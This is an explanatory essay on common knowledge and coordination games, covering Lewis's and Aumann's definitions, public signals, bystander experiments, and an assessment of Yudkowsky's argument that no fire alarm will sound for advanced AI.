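# Common knowledge and the argument that there is no fire alarm for advanced AI

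## What common knowledge is, and why it differs from everyone knowing

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis was the first to analyze the idea fully, in his book *Convention* (1969), and the mathematician Robert Aumann defined it in terms of probability theory in 1976. Economists, linguists and computer scientists have since used it to explain how people act together.

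This distinction also matters for alarms. A siren can change what people in a room do even if they have all noticed the smoke and learn nothing new about the danger from the siren. Eliezer Yudkowsky relies on this claim in a 2017 essay, where he argues that no fire alarm will sound for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do). The claim holds under conditions that a small example can make exact.

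### Private, mutual and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student already knows that the instructor will be late. If only one student had heard the news, it would be her private knowledge. Since they have all heard, it is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows it, whether or not anyone knows that the others know. Each student may well think that she alone has heard. Then one of them says out loud, "Peter told me he will be late again." Nobody learns anything new about Peter, the instructor, but the remark turns mutual knowledge into common knowledge. Each student now knows that the others know, knows that the others know that everyone knows, and so on indefinitely.

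The difference affects behaviour when people have to match each other's choices. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, discusses a game from the philosopher Daniel Greco. A professor asks her students to write down a US state without conferring, and each of them gets $10 if they all write the same one (the state they are in doesn't count). If she first tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, Maine becomes the obvious answer. In another version, she whispers this to each student separately and adds that she is telling nobody else. Every student still knows where she grew up, but none of them has any reason to expect the others to write "Maine".

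The professor could also whisper to each student that she has told everyone about Maine, but that nobody else knows she has told everyone. Now everyone knows that everyone knows, but this still doesn't help much, because each student believes that the others each think they are the only one who knows. Lederman numbers these levels. At level one everyone knows the fact, at level two everyone knows that everyone knows it, and common knowledge is mutual knowledge at every level. It seems that a suitably misleading whisper could stop the students' knowledge at any chosen level, which is the usual argument that no finite number of levels is enough.

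Lederman is not convinced by that argument, and he has a point, because whispers of this kind quickly become hard to follow. He cites experiments in which people performed at about chance when they had to remember reports with six nested attitudes. Readers' feeling that the deeper whispers fail may come only from doubting that the students could follow them.

Perfect reasoners, though, can need the higher levels. In an old puzzle that the encyclopedia retells, some diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. If only one diner is messy, she sees only clean faces, so she wipes her own at the first ring. If there are two, each sees one messy face and waits. When neither wipes at the first ring, each realises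 that the other also sees a messy face. That face can only be her own, so both wipe at the second ring. By the same reasoning, *k* messy diners all wipe their faces at ring *k*.

When two or more diners are messy, the cook's announcement tells them something they could all already see, but their reasoning can't start without it. Two messy diners each know that somebody is messy, but neither can be sure that the other knows it. Five messy diners have four levels of mutual knowledge and need a fifth. No fixed number of levels is enough for every picnic, because each additional messy diner requires one more.

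Most of what people do about a fire is more like the professor's game than the picnic. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do, so people's expectations of each other determine the outcome. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, so if the store has four floors, there are four equilibria in which the couple meet. Neither can work out where to go just from knowing the store perfectly. He should try the second floor only if he expects her to be there, and she will be there only if she expects him, so each has to consider what the other expects.

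### Lewis's definition

Lewis wanted to explain how people settle such problems without an explicit agreement, as they do when they all drive on the same side of the road. His definition of common knowledge starts from something out in the world that people share. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes it in full. A fact is common knowledge in a population if some state of affairs A holds and meets these conditions:

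1. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has this reason.
3. A indicates to everyone the fact in question.

Lewis calls such a state of affairs a basis for common knowledge. In the classroom, the basis is the student's remark, spoken aloud. The students heard it, so they have reason to believe that it occurred. They were all present, so they also have reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it occurred. The remark also gives them reason to believe that the instructor will be late. The professor's whisper meets the other conditions but fails condition 2, because it gives a student reason to believe something about Maine but no reason to believe that anyone else has heard it.

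Here, A "indicates" B to a person if, given reason to believe that A holds, she would *thereby* have reason to believe B. Vromen stresses the word "thereby", which requires her reason for believing B to depend on her reason for believing A. Without it, the remark about Peter would indicate to a student everything that she has reason to believe anyway, including that Paris is in France. What a remark or a siren indicates therefore depends on the hearer's background information and habits of inference, so Lewis adds the premise that members of the population share these closely enough and have reason to believe that they do.

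The higher levels then follow. A student has reason to believe that the remark occurred, and hence that the instructor will be late. She also has reason to believe that her neighbour has reason to believe that the remark occurred. Since he draws inferences much as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that the instructor will be late. The remark therefore indicates this conclusion to her and, because they reason alike, to him as well. Repeating the step gives a third level, and so on without limit.

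Lewis only sketched this proof. Vromen points out that the step that transfers an inference from one person to another does not follow from Lewis's definitions and has to be assumed. In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, Cubitt and Sugden (2003) rebuilt the theory more formally and argued that economists had overlooked some of its best features because they encountered common knowledge later, through other theorists.

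Lewis defines common knowledge by reasons to believe, not actual beliefs, because nobody runs through infinitely many thoughts on hearing that a class will start late. A person can have a reason to believe something without ever thinking of it. The levels are, in Lewis's words, "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", and he expected people to form actual beliefs at only the first few. But people act on what they believe, not on what they have reason to believe. Someone with every reason to notice a siren may be lost in thought and miss it. To get from reasons to beliefs, Lewis needs further premises about how rational people are and how rational they take each other to be. He also came to regret the name "common knowledge", because his definition doesn't guarantee that the fact is true. The student could have misheard Peter, for example.

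The worry about finite minds may be exaggerated in any case, because an ordinary person can hold infinitely many beliefs. Lederman, for example, observes that he believes, for every number *n* above zero, that no one has ever seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times.

Imprecise eyesight is another obstacle to common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) discusses a case in which two game-show contestants have a clear view of each other and of the stage. The hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with one whose mast is 300 cm tall. If the new mast is taller and both contestants press a button, they win $1,000 each. A contestant who presses alone, or when the new mast is not taller, loses $100. The new mast is obviously taller, and both can see the other looking at it, but neither judges heights exactly. Suppose the margin of error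 is 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, he cannot rule out that it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, she could not rule out that it looks 280 cm tall to Roman, and after twenty such steps the height reaches 100 cm. By that point, some claim of the form "he knows that she knows that he knows the new mast is taller" is no longer true.

Bozdag and Roy reply that Lewis's version still holds, because failing to rule something out is far weaker than having reason to believe it. Neither contestant has reason to believe that the mast is anywhere near 100 cm. They assume that the shared view of the stage is a basis in Lewis's sense, which a determined sceptic would contest. Even so, Lewis's version seems to fit real crowds better, since their members see and hear imprecisely.

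### Aumann's definition and the agreement theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines knowledge using states of the world rather than reasons. A state is a full description of how things might be, and an event is a set of states. A person's information partition groups the states into cells, so that what she can observe lets her tell apart states in different cells but not states in the same cell. She knows an event if every state in her present cell belongs to it, since the event has then happened whichever of those states is the real one.

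Aumann finds what two people commonly know by taking the meet of their partitions, which is the finest common coarsening of the two. We can construct it by starting with the cells from both partitions and merging any that overlap until no overlaps remain. An event is common knowledge in a given state if the meet's cell containing that state lies entirely inside the event.

An example with two people, Ann and Ben, shows how this relates to "and so on without end". Ann knows an event if her cell lies inside it. She knows that Ben knows it if every cell of Ben's that overlaps her cell also lies inside it. She knows that Ben knows that she knows it if the same holds for every cell of hers that overlaps one of those cells of Ben's. Each further "knows that" extends the check to the next set of overlapping cells. The meet's cell contains every cell that can be reached this way, so checking that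 it lies inside the event covers all the levels at once.

Aumann used the definition to prove a result now called the agreement theorem. He published it "with some diffidence" because it is so easy once the definition is in place. A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before getting any private information, and a posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal.

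To prove this, let *P* be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. *P* is a union of Ann's cells, and since her posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value *q* in each of them. So for each of these cells, the probability of the event and the cell together is *q* times the probability of the cell. Summing over the cells shows that the probability of the event given *P* is *q*. The same sum over Ben's cells shows that this probability is also his posterior, so the two posteriors are equal.

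Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough to make two people agree. In Aumann's counterexample there are four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and the event occurs in states 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. In state 1 the first gives the event a probability of 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. They can go on disagreeing because the second cannot rule out state 3, where the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

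Conversation can close such gaps. Suppose two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

All this depends on the common prior, an assumption that people dispute. The economist John Harsanyi defended it on the ground that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily", and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Anyone who wants to explain an open, lasting disagreement has to give up either the common prior or the assumption that the parties have common knowledge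 of what each believes and how each came to believe it.

The theorem is about common knowledge of *opinions*. Common knowledge of an event, such as an alarm sounding, is much easier to achieve, and people who have it can still disagree about what the event shows. Two colleagues hear a siren in plain view of each other. One takes it for a drill, because there was a drill last week, and the other takes it for a fire. They have common knowledge that the siren sounded but not that there is a fire, because, in Lewis's terms, the siren does not indicate the same thing to both.

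### Ann, Ben and the siren

Suppose Ann and Ben are in a building that may be on fire. Ben can see any smoke from where he sits, but he cannot tell whether Ann can.

| State | Probability | What happens | States Ann cannot rule out | States Ben cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.06 | Smoke, and Ann sees it | a | a, b |
| b | 0.14 | Smoke, but something blocks Ann's view | b, c | a, b |
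| c | 0.80 | No smoke | b, c | c |

They each choose, at the same time, whether to react or stay put. Reacting is worth 3 if there is smoke and the other person reacts too. Otherwise it is worth −2, because of the wasted effort and embarrassment. Staying put is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that there is smoke and the other person reacts, reacting is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 on average, which is better than staying put only if *p* exceeds 0.4.

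Suppose the real state is a. Ann and Ben both see the smoke, so it is mutual knowledge. Ann also knows that Ben knows. But Ben does not know that Ann knows, because he cannot rule out state b, where she would not know. The smoke is therefore not common knowledge. Ann's cell {b, c} overlaps Ben's cell {a, b}, so the meet has a single cell containing all three states, and one of those states has no smoke.

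When Ann sees no smoke, her cell is {b, c}, and the chance of smoke there is 0.14/0.94, or about 0.15. This is below 0.4, so she would stay put even if Ben were certain to react to smoke. Ben can work this out. When he sees smoke, his cell is {a, b}, and he knows that Ann might react in a but will not in b. The chance of a, given smoke, is 0.06/0.20, or 0.3, which is also below 0.4, so Ben stays put. Ann can work that out too, so in state a she stays put even though she sees the smoke. Nobody reacts in any state, and this is the only equilibrium, because each step ruled out reacting whatever the remaining choices might be.

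Suppose there is now a siren that both of them hear and that sounds exactly when there is smoke. Ann can then tell all three states apart, so her cells become {a}, {b} and {c}. Ben's cells don't change. The cells of the meet are now {a, b} and {c}, and {a, b} lies inside the event "there is smoke", so the smoke is common knowledge whenever the siren sounds.

In state a, Ann and Ben learn nothing new about the smoke from the siren, because both could already see it. Ben still cannot tell whether Ann saw the smoke herself, but this no longer matters to him because she would have heard the siren in state b too. If each expects the other to react when the siren sounds, each assigns probability 1 to there being smoke and the other reacting. Reacting then has a payoff of 3, so reacting together has become an equilibrium.

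Even with the siren, Ann and Ben may both stay seated. If Ann expects Ben to ignore it, her chance of company is 0 and she does best to stay in her chair, and the same goes for Ben. The siren makes it possible for them to act together, but something else, such as drills or habit, has to make them expect it of each other. Common knowledge is also not always necessary. If the threshold were 0.25, Ben's 0.3 would have been enough, and the two could have reacted together in state a without a siren. A weaker notion, common *p*-belief, covers such cases.

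The siren also conveys more information than state a suggests. In state b, Ann learns of the smoke from the siren, and her probability of smoke rises from about 0.15 to 1. State b accounts for 70% of the times the siren sounds, and Ben can rely on Ann in state a only because she would have heard the siren in state b.

Replacing the siren with a different device would avoid this. Whenever there is smoke, the device would show Ben whether Ann has a clear view of it, and both would know that he can see this. Ben could then tell state a from state b, the smoke would be common knowledge in state a, and reacting together would be an equilibrium there, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the smoke in any of the three states.

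## How public events create common knowledge, and how much of it people need

Eye contact can show people what others have noticed, much like the device that shows Ben whether Ann can see the smoke. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) imagines two co-workers riding home on a packed bus, one near the front door and one near the back. A friend on the pavement yells an invitation for them both to have a drink. Each wants to go only if the other goes too, and they have to decide separately. If the man at the back hears the yell but can't find his colleague in the crowd, he stays on, since she may be asleep. If he sees her look up but can't tell whether she has seen him, he also stays on, because she may think he missed the yell. If their eyes meet as the friend yells, both get off.

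This depends on how much they want each other's company. If the person yelling is the woman's boyfriend, she will get off no matter what her colleague does, so her colleague only needs to know that she heard. The higher levels of knowledge matter when each person's choice depends on the other's.

Chwe, a game theorist, argues that ceremonies, rallies and mass broadcasts create common knowledge among many people, as eye contact does between two. At a royal procession, for example, every onlooker can see everyone else looking. Chwe thinks this adds to the procession's power, which scholars usually explain by its meaning or the emotions it stirs, and he accepts that those matter too. If people obey a ruler or rebel against one partly because they expect others to, common knowledge helps explain why rulers hold processions and why censors crack down hardest on public communication.

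When Egypt's president, Anwar el-Sadat, tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. A customer might notice that her loaf had shrunk, but she couldn't tell how many other people had noticed. Some people probably never noticed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publicity. It still suggests why a government would prefer shrinking loaves to raising the price.

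Seating can also help create common knowledge. In an inward-facing circle, people can see that everyone else is paying attention, whereas in rows they mostly see the backs of heads. Chwe finds such circles in the kivas of the prehistoric American Southwest (round ritual rooms, partly underground), in the city hall of Fort Worth, Texas, and in the festivals of the French Revolution. Circles are also an old symbol of unity, which could explain their use just as well, but the architect in Fort Worth gave the practical reason that audience members would be able to see each other's reactions.

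### What advertisers pay for

Chwe drew quantitative evidence from television advertising. In January 1984 Apple introduced its Macintosh computer in a commercial during the Super Bowl, the American football final and the most popular regular programme on US television. The Macintosh was incompatible with other personal computers, so its owners could easily exchange data only with each other, and they would have little software if few people bought one. Potential buyers therefore faced a coordination game. Viewers learned about the machine and also that a huge number of other people had just heard about it.

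Between 1989 and 2000, beer companies ran 86 Super Bowl commercials, soft drink companies 71 and car makers 70, while batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereals had two each. People drink beer together and see each other's cars, but few know which batteries their friends use. The Super Bowl's audience of male football fans might explain much of this list, but it less easily explains the ads for Monster.com, a job-listing website that is useful to job seekers only if employers use it too. Monster.com also advertised during a television interview with Monica Lewinsky, the former White House intern, which drew a similarly large audience and had nothing to do with football.

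Chwe also examined 119 brands that advertised on three US networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He classed 18 of them as "social", meaning that people are more likely to buy them if others do. These were thirteen beers, two computer brands, a pizza chain, a wine and the US Army. On average, the social brands bought slots on shows that 7.1 million households watched, compared with 5.6 million for the other brands. They also paid $10.20 per thousand households, compared with $5.40.

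Most of the difference in price comes from who is watching, because advertisers pay more to reach working women, middle-aged men and households with high incomes. When Chwe adjusts for this and for how many different households a campaign reaches in a month, the extra amount that social brands pay falls from $4.29 per thousand households to $1.17, which is still about 20%. He also finds that other brands with similar budgets paid much less per household, which is evidence against the idea that social brands pay more because they advertise so heavily that they run out of cheap slots. Slots on popular shows may be expensive because viewers remember the commercials better or because networks drive harder bargains over those shows, but Chwe argues that neither would explain why social brands in particular buy them.

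I would not put much weight on that last 20%.

Thirteen of the 18 social brands are beers, so the results may have more to do with beer drinkers than with coordination. Camera makers, which count as nonsocial, paid even more per household than the brewers. The prices are also estimates from Nielsen, an audience research company, not contract prices. Chwe himself raises the case of Master Lock, which spent most of its 1991 advertising budget on one Super Bowl commercial. Lock buyers don't need others to buy the same lock, but they do want thieves to have heard that it is tough.

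### A drama heard alone and in public

The advertising data don't measure what viewers thought other viewers knew or believed. *How does media influence social norms* (Arias, 2018) reports an experiment with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, that came closer to doing so. It took place in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people. A local organisation helped produce a 57-minute audio drama in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent.

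The town hall has a loudspeaker on its roof, but the hilly ground keeps the sound from reaching part of the town. The loudspeaker played the drama once, and randomly chosen households within earshot were also invited to listen together in a cafeteria next to the town hall. Out of earshot, fieldworkers gave randomly chosen households the drama on a CD and hinted that nobody else was getting it. The remaining households there received nothing. Arias then surveyed 340 people in 200 households and compared each group with those who had received nothing.

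| Outcome | Invited to the meeting | Loudspeaker only | CD at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem (standard deviations) | +0.63 | +0.43 | −0.14 |
| Would interrupt a neighbour's assault on his wife or call the police (percentage points) | +14 | +10 | −4 |
| Signed a petition for a support group (percentage points) | +16 | +1 | −3 |

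None of the differences for the CD group is statistically significant, even though these listeners heard an explicit statement that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. Hearing this alone at home apparently did little to convince people that their neighbours believed it. The loudspeaker changed beliefs about the neighbours, but it had no clear effect on who signed the petition. Ann and Ben's siren has the same limitation, because it makes it possible for them to act together but doesn't ensure that they will.

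Access to the loudspeaker depended on the hills and wasn't randomly assigned, so comparing public with private listening requires the two parts of town to be otherwise alike. Arias found that they were similar in a range of household characteristics, but they may have differed in ways he couldn't observe. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, so the effect of the meeting may have come partly from the invitation itself, which told people that others would be listening, or from conversations afterwards. The estimates for the CD are also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. People invited to the meeting were more pessimistic than the CD group about whether violence would decline, perhaps because they now had a clearer idea of how common it was.

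### The electronic mail game

Even a loudspeaker announcement in a small town doesn't create full common knowledge, because any listener may wonder whether a neighbour was out or asleep. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with his "electronic mail game" that falling slightly short of common knowledge can make coordination impossible.

In one version, Ann and Ben are in separate rooms. Reacting alone, or when there is no smoke, now has a payoff of -4 instead of -2. Reacting together to real smoke still has a payoff of 3, so reacting is worthwhile for either of them only if the chance that there is smoke and the other also reacts exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. The chance of smoke is 0.2, and only Ann can see it. If there is smoke, her computer automatically sends a message to Ben's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance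 of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ann and Ben can each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

Every message that arrives adds a level of mutual knowledge. After the first, both know about the smoke, and after the second, both know that both know. When there is smoke, nine messages get through on average, yet neither of them ever reacts:

1. If Ben's computer has sent nothing, the chance of smoke is only about 0.02, so he stays put.
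2. If Ann's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost (a 10% chance) or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost (a 9% chance). The first is more likely, with a probability of 10/19, or about 0.53, and in that case Ben stays put. Her chance of company is therefore at most 0.47, so she stays put too.
3. If Ben's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost or Ann's reply to it did. The odds are the same as before. If his message got lost, Ann has sent only one and stays put, so he does as well.

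The same reasoning applies to two messages, three messages and so on, so even a hundred confirmations are not enough. A more reliable network wouldn't help, because it is always slightly more likely that the earlier of the two messages got lost. But the result depends on the payoffs. With the original cost of 2, the threshold is 0.4, so Ann's 0.47 is enough and the two can react together after a single message.

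*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) shows that the problem can also arise in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. An example from Chwe helps to show why partial meetings may not be enough. Four people stand at the corners of a square, and each talks only to her two neighbours. All four are willing to join a protest if at least three people take part, so each knows of three willing people, including herself. But she doesn't know whether her neighbours' other neighbour, at the opposite corner, is willing. She therefore can't count on her neighbours to join, and nobody does. If the same number of friendships were arranged so that three of the four people all talked to each other, those three would join.

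### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a weaker condition that people can meet. A fact is common *p*-belief if it meets the definition of common knowledge with "knows" replaced at every level by "believes with probability at least *p*". Common *p*-belief became a main theme of research on how much small departures from common knowledge matter, which Morris and Shin review in *Approximate common knowledge and co-ordination*.

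With Ann and Ben's original threshold of 0.4, any *p* above 0.7 is enough. Suppose the smoke is common *p*-belief, and each expects the other to react whenever it is. The chance that Ann is wrong about the smoke is at most 1 − *p*, and so is the chance that she is wrong about Ben reacting. The chance that she is right about both is therefore at least 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which exceeds 0.4 when *p* exceeds 0.7. With the higher threshold of 4/7, *p* has to exceed about 0.79.

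These values are always sufficient but not always necessary. In the electronic mail game, anyone who has received a message is certain about the smoke and can be wrong only about the other person, so 0.47 was enough at the lower threshold.

Suppose a siren replaces the messages. It sounds whenever there is smoke and at no other time, and Ann and Ben each have an independent 95% chance of hearing it. Neither ever knows that the other has heard it, so they have only one level of mutual knowledge. But anyone who hears it is 95% confident that the other has too. When both hear it, the smoke is common 0.95-belief, and they can react together even with the higher threshold. Ten delivered messages would give them ten levels of mutual knowledge, but the smoke would be common *p*-belief only for *p* up to 0.47. An imperfect siren is therefore much better for acting together than a long chain of private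 confirmations.

### How people reason about what others know

Common *p*-belief still has infinitely many levels, and nobody in a crowd works through them. Chwe thinks the most plausible explanation is that people recognise from experience the situations that usually produce common knowledge, such as meeting face to face. This can go wrong in unfamiliar settings. At a research laboratory with video links between offices, a psychologist and a male colleague were both changing for jujitsu when he covered his camera with his jacket. She could no longer see him, so she assumed he couldn't see her, forgetting that her own camera was still on.

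Experiments by Thomas, DeScioli, Pinker and colleagues tested whether people treat public signals differently from private ones. Participants imagined being one of two hunters who could not talk to each other. Each could hunt small game alone or try for a large animal, which they could catch only together. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reports that participants chose the joint hunt more often when a public smoke signal announced the large animal than when the news came through a series of one-way messages. But this doesn't show that they were thinking about each other's knowledge, because a public signal can coordinate behavior without any thought, as when corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon.

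De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people directly what the characters in a story would believe. In one story, Edward is watering a garden when a car crashes in front of him. In the public version, his neighbour Sally is there with him. In the one-sided version, Sally's roommate phones her to say that Edward saw a crash, but Edward doesn't know about the call. Sixty participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, including some about what Sally knew that he knew.

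After public events, their average certainty was 87.7% for the event itself, 76.2% for thoughts with two levels of embedding, 74.1% for four levels and 72.5% for six. It fell most between the event itself and two levels, and little after that. Certainty about the embedded thoughts was far lower after one-sided information.

Participants also saw a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could follow, and judged whether such a belief would be justified no matter how many levels it had. After public events, 63.3% said yes, compared with 23.3% after one-sided information. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two library guards who see someone spill coffee. When the guards were in plain view of each other, 89.5% said yes, compared with 17.5% when each guard saw the spill without seeing the other.

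The participants who said yes in the private and one-sided cases treated limited knowledge as if it were common knowledge, an error the researchers call recursion extrapolation. De Freitas and Pinker made a version of this error while designing the second study, and Huang spotted it. The opposite error is recursion collapse, in which people lose track of who knows what about whom. It probably explains some of the decline in certainty after public events, where a perfect reasoner would be equally certain at every level. Both studies were small, and the participants had nothing at stake. Some of the apparent extrapolation may also reflect a reluctance to use the ends of the rating scale.

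Extrapolation can help people as well as mislead them. If Ann and Ben both see the smoke and each wrongly assumes that this is common knowledge, they may both get up, which is the best outcome for them. If only Ben sees it and makes the same assumption, he gets up alone. He may also decide not to mention the smoke, because he thinks everyone already knows.

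## The fire alarm argument, premise by premise

Ann and Ben stay in their chairs because neither can count on the other to get up. Yudkowsky thinks that people who worry about AI are in a similar position. His 2017 essay answers those who say that work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, can wait until AGI is visibly close. The argument has four steps:

1. In company, people ignore ambiguous signs of danger for fear of looking foolish.
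2. A fire alarm frees them by creating common knowledge of the fire, which makes it socially safe to leave.
3. No sign of AGI will be beyond dispute until AGI itself exists, so nothing will play the alarm's part.
4. People who wait for an alarm will therefore act too late, if they act at all.

### The smoke-filled room

The evidence that people are less likely to act when others are present comes mainly from one experiment. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

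Eight other groups consisted of three real participants. If each participant had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of these groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did so in three of them. In the other five, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Only one of the 24 people reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

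Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which people are privately worried but take each other's outward calm as a sign that the others aren't. Each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same.

The general pattern has held up. *Bystander Effect* (2019) describes a 1981 review of more than 50 studies, which concluded that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. It also describes later research on security-camera footage from several countries, in which large groups of bystanders were more helpful than the laboratory work had suggested. An emergency in the street is often easier to recognise than smoke from a vent, so the footage is limited evidence about how people respond to ambiguous danger.

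It is much less clear whether embarrassment explains the result. Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting, points out in *Beyond fire alarms* that other people's calm can be evidence. The students who stayed were right that there was no fire. Deferring to two relaxed strangers seems reasonable, which makes the 10% figure less damning than it looks. This defense is weaker for the groups of three real students, because each student's calm was partly a response to the others' calm, so the three together had little more evidence than one student alone.

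The students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two, in different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They also claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room, which is hard to reconcile with the results, so their testimony isn't a reliable guide to why they acted as they did. Still, their account fits the explanation Latané and Darley favoured, that calm companions change what people take the smoke to be. If they were right, the students were not hiding a fear of fire, and making it socially safe to leave would not have been enough to make them go.

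An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists is harder to explain by embarrassment. Participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a seizure. Those who believed that four other people could hear it were slower and less likely to help, although none of those people could see them. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on this research, lists diffusion of responsibility as one of two main causes, meaning that everyone hopes someone else will act first and bear the burden.

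Grace also doubts that looking frightened is a special kind of embarrassment. She finds it similarly hard to wear a cape in public, or to walk out of a film her friends are watching. Getting up may feel like asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. To tell the two explanations apart, she suggests considering someone who announces that she is going outside because she is unreasonably cautious. This admits fear but makes no demand on the group. If the problem were fear of looking afraid, the announcement would make leaving harder. Grace guesses it would make leaving easier.

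### What a siren adds

Yudkowsky can't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire. He considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people leave without feeling awkward when an alarm sounds. If people stayed seated near smoke because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate even more at an alarm. He concludes that they stayed because they worried about what the others would think, and that the alarm removes this worry.

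But people do hesitate at alarms. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, told participants the study was about visual attention, then set off a real fire alarm, with a siren and flashing lights, ten minutes into a dull matching task. Of 25 people who were alone in the laboratory, 17 walked to the exit. When an actor working beside the participant left, 23 of 25 participants left too. When the actor glanced at the alarm and went back to the task, only 3 of 25 left, about the same proportion as in the smoke experiment with passive actors. The pattern was the same but weaker in a virtual copy of the room, where 9, 15 and 6 people left. Only a fifth of the participants in the real room said they had thought the alarm was part of the experiment.

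*Impact of Negative Emotion and Social Influence on Pre-Evacuation Decision-Making* (2025) reports a similar effect of passive companions during an unannounced alarm, though with just 22 participants.

A siren that two people hear while standing side by side is about as public as an event can be, and De Freitas and colleagues found that people readily infer common knowledge from such events. In this experiment, hearing the siren together made little difference unless the companion also moved, as the example of Ann and Ben would suggest. Embarrassment in front of a companion also can't explain why 8 of the 25 people who were alone stayed. The passive companion was following a script, so the experiment doesn't show how two real strangers would have behaved.

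Grace also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. The evacuation researcher Ed Galea has said that diners who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for. Grace is unsure how well the evidence supports this explanation. Another of her examples is a film in which people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then responded quickly when a person in a vest told them to go.

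Grace then asks what an alarm makes common knowledge. If it's only the fact that the alarm is ringing, everyone still has to judge how seriously to take it and can still look foolish. It can hardly be a particular chance of fire, because few people know what chance an alarm implies. If it's that leaving is now acceptable, something must have made it acceptable beforehand. She thinks the best candidate is that it's time to leave, since people then don't have to judge the risk themselves. Even so, she would expect to look silly to her housemates if she stood outside because of an alarm with no smoke.

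She adds that alarms sometimes fail, so nobody who hears one can be certain that everyone will treat it as permission to leave. But an alarm can work without that certainty. Common *p*-belief is often enough for people to act together, and a school can make *p* quite high by holding regular drills.

Grace's other explanations are harder to dismiss. She guesses that alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, especially sleepers. In dormitories and schools, people leave because an authority requires it, and whoever wrote the rule did so long before any emergency, when caution couldn't make them look scared. Leaving may also be the norm, or something a person has already promised to do if the alarm goes off. An alarm also provides evidence that doesn't depend on one person's senses. If Grace gets up because she smells smoke, others may doubt her sense of smell, but she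 can justify looking around by pointing to the alarm.

Authority and norms overlap with Yudkowsky's common-knowledge explanation, because they work better when everyone knows that everyone knows the rule. But an alarm can wake a sleeper without common knowledge. Common knowledge is probably one of several reasons alarms get people to leave, and the laboratory evidence suggests that it has less effect than seeing someone else leave.

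### Which responses need company

Another, more basic difficulty is that reacting in Ann and Ben's game helps a player only if the other reacts too, whereas someone who walks out of a burning building alone still escapes.

Embarrassment can turn leaving into a coordination game, but only when the danger is uncertain. Suppose Ann gains 10 by escaping a real fire, loses 1 in effort by getting up, and loses another 2 in embarrassment if she leaves without Ben. If the chance of fire is *p*, her expected payoff is 10*p* − 1 if they leave together and 10*p* − 3 if she leaves alone. She should stay if *p* is below 0.1 and leave if it's above 0.3, whatever Ben does. In between, she should leave only if she expects him to come.

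Yudkowsky's comparison of smoke and alarms makes sense within that range. If smoke under the door means a 25% chance of fire and a siren means 15%, Ann might stay through the smoke because she is unsure whether Ben will leave, but go when the siren sounds because she expects him to go too. Once the danger is clear enough, she will leave whatever Ben does, even without a siren.

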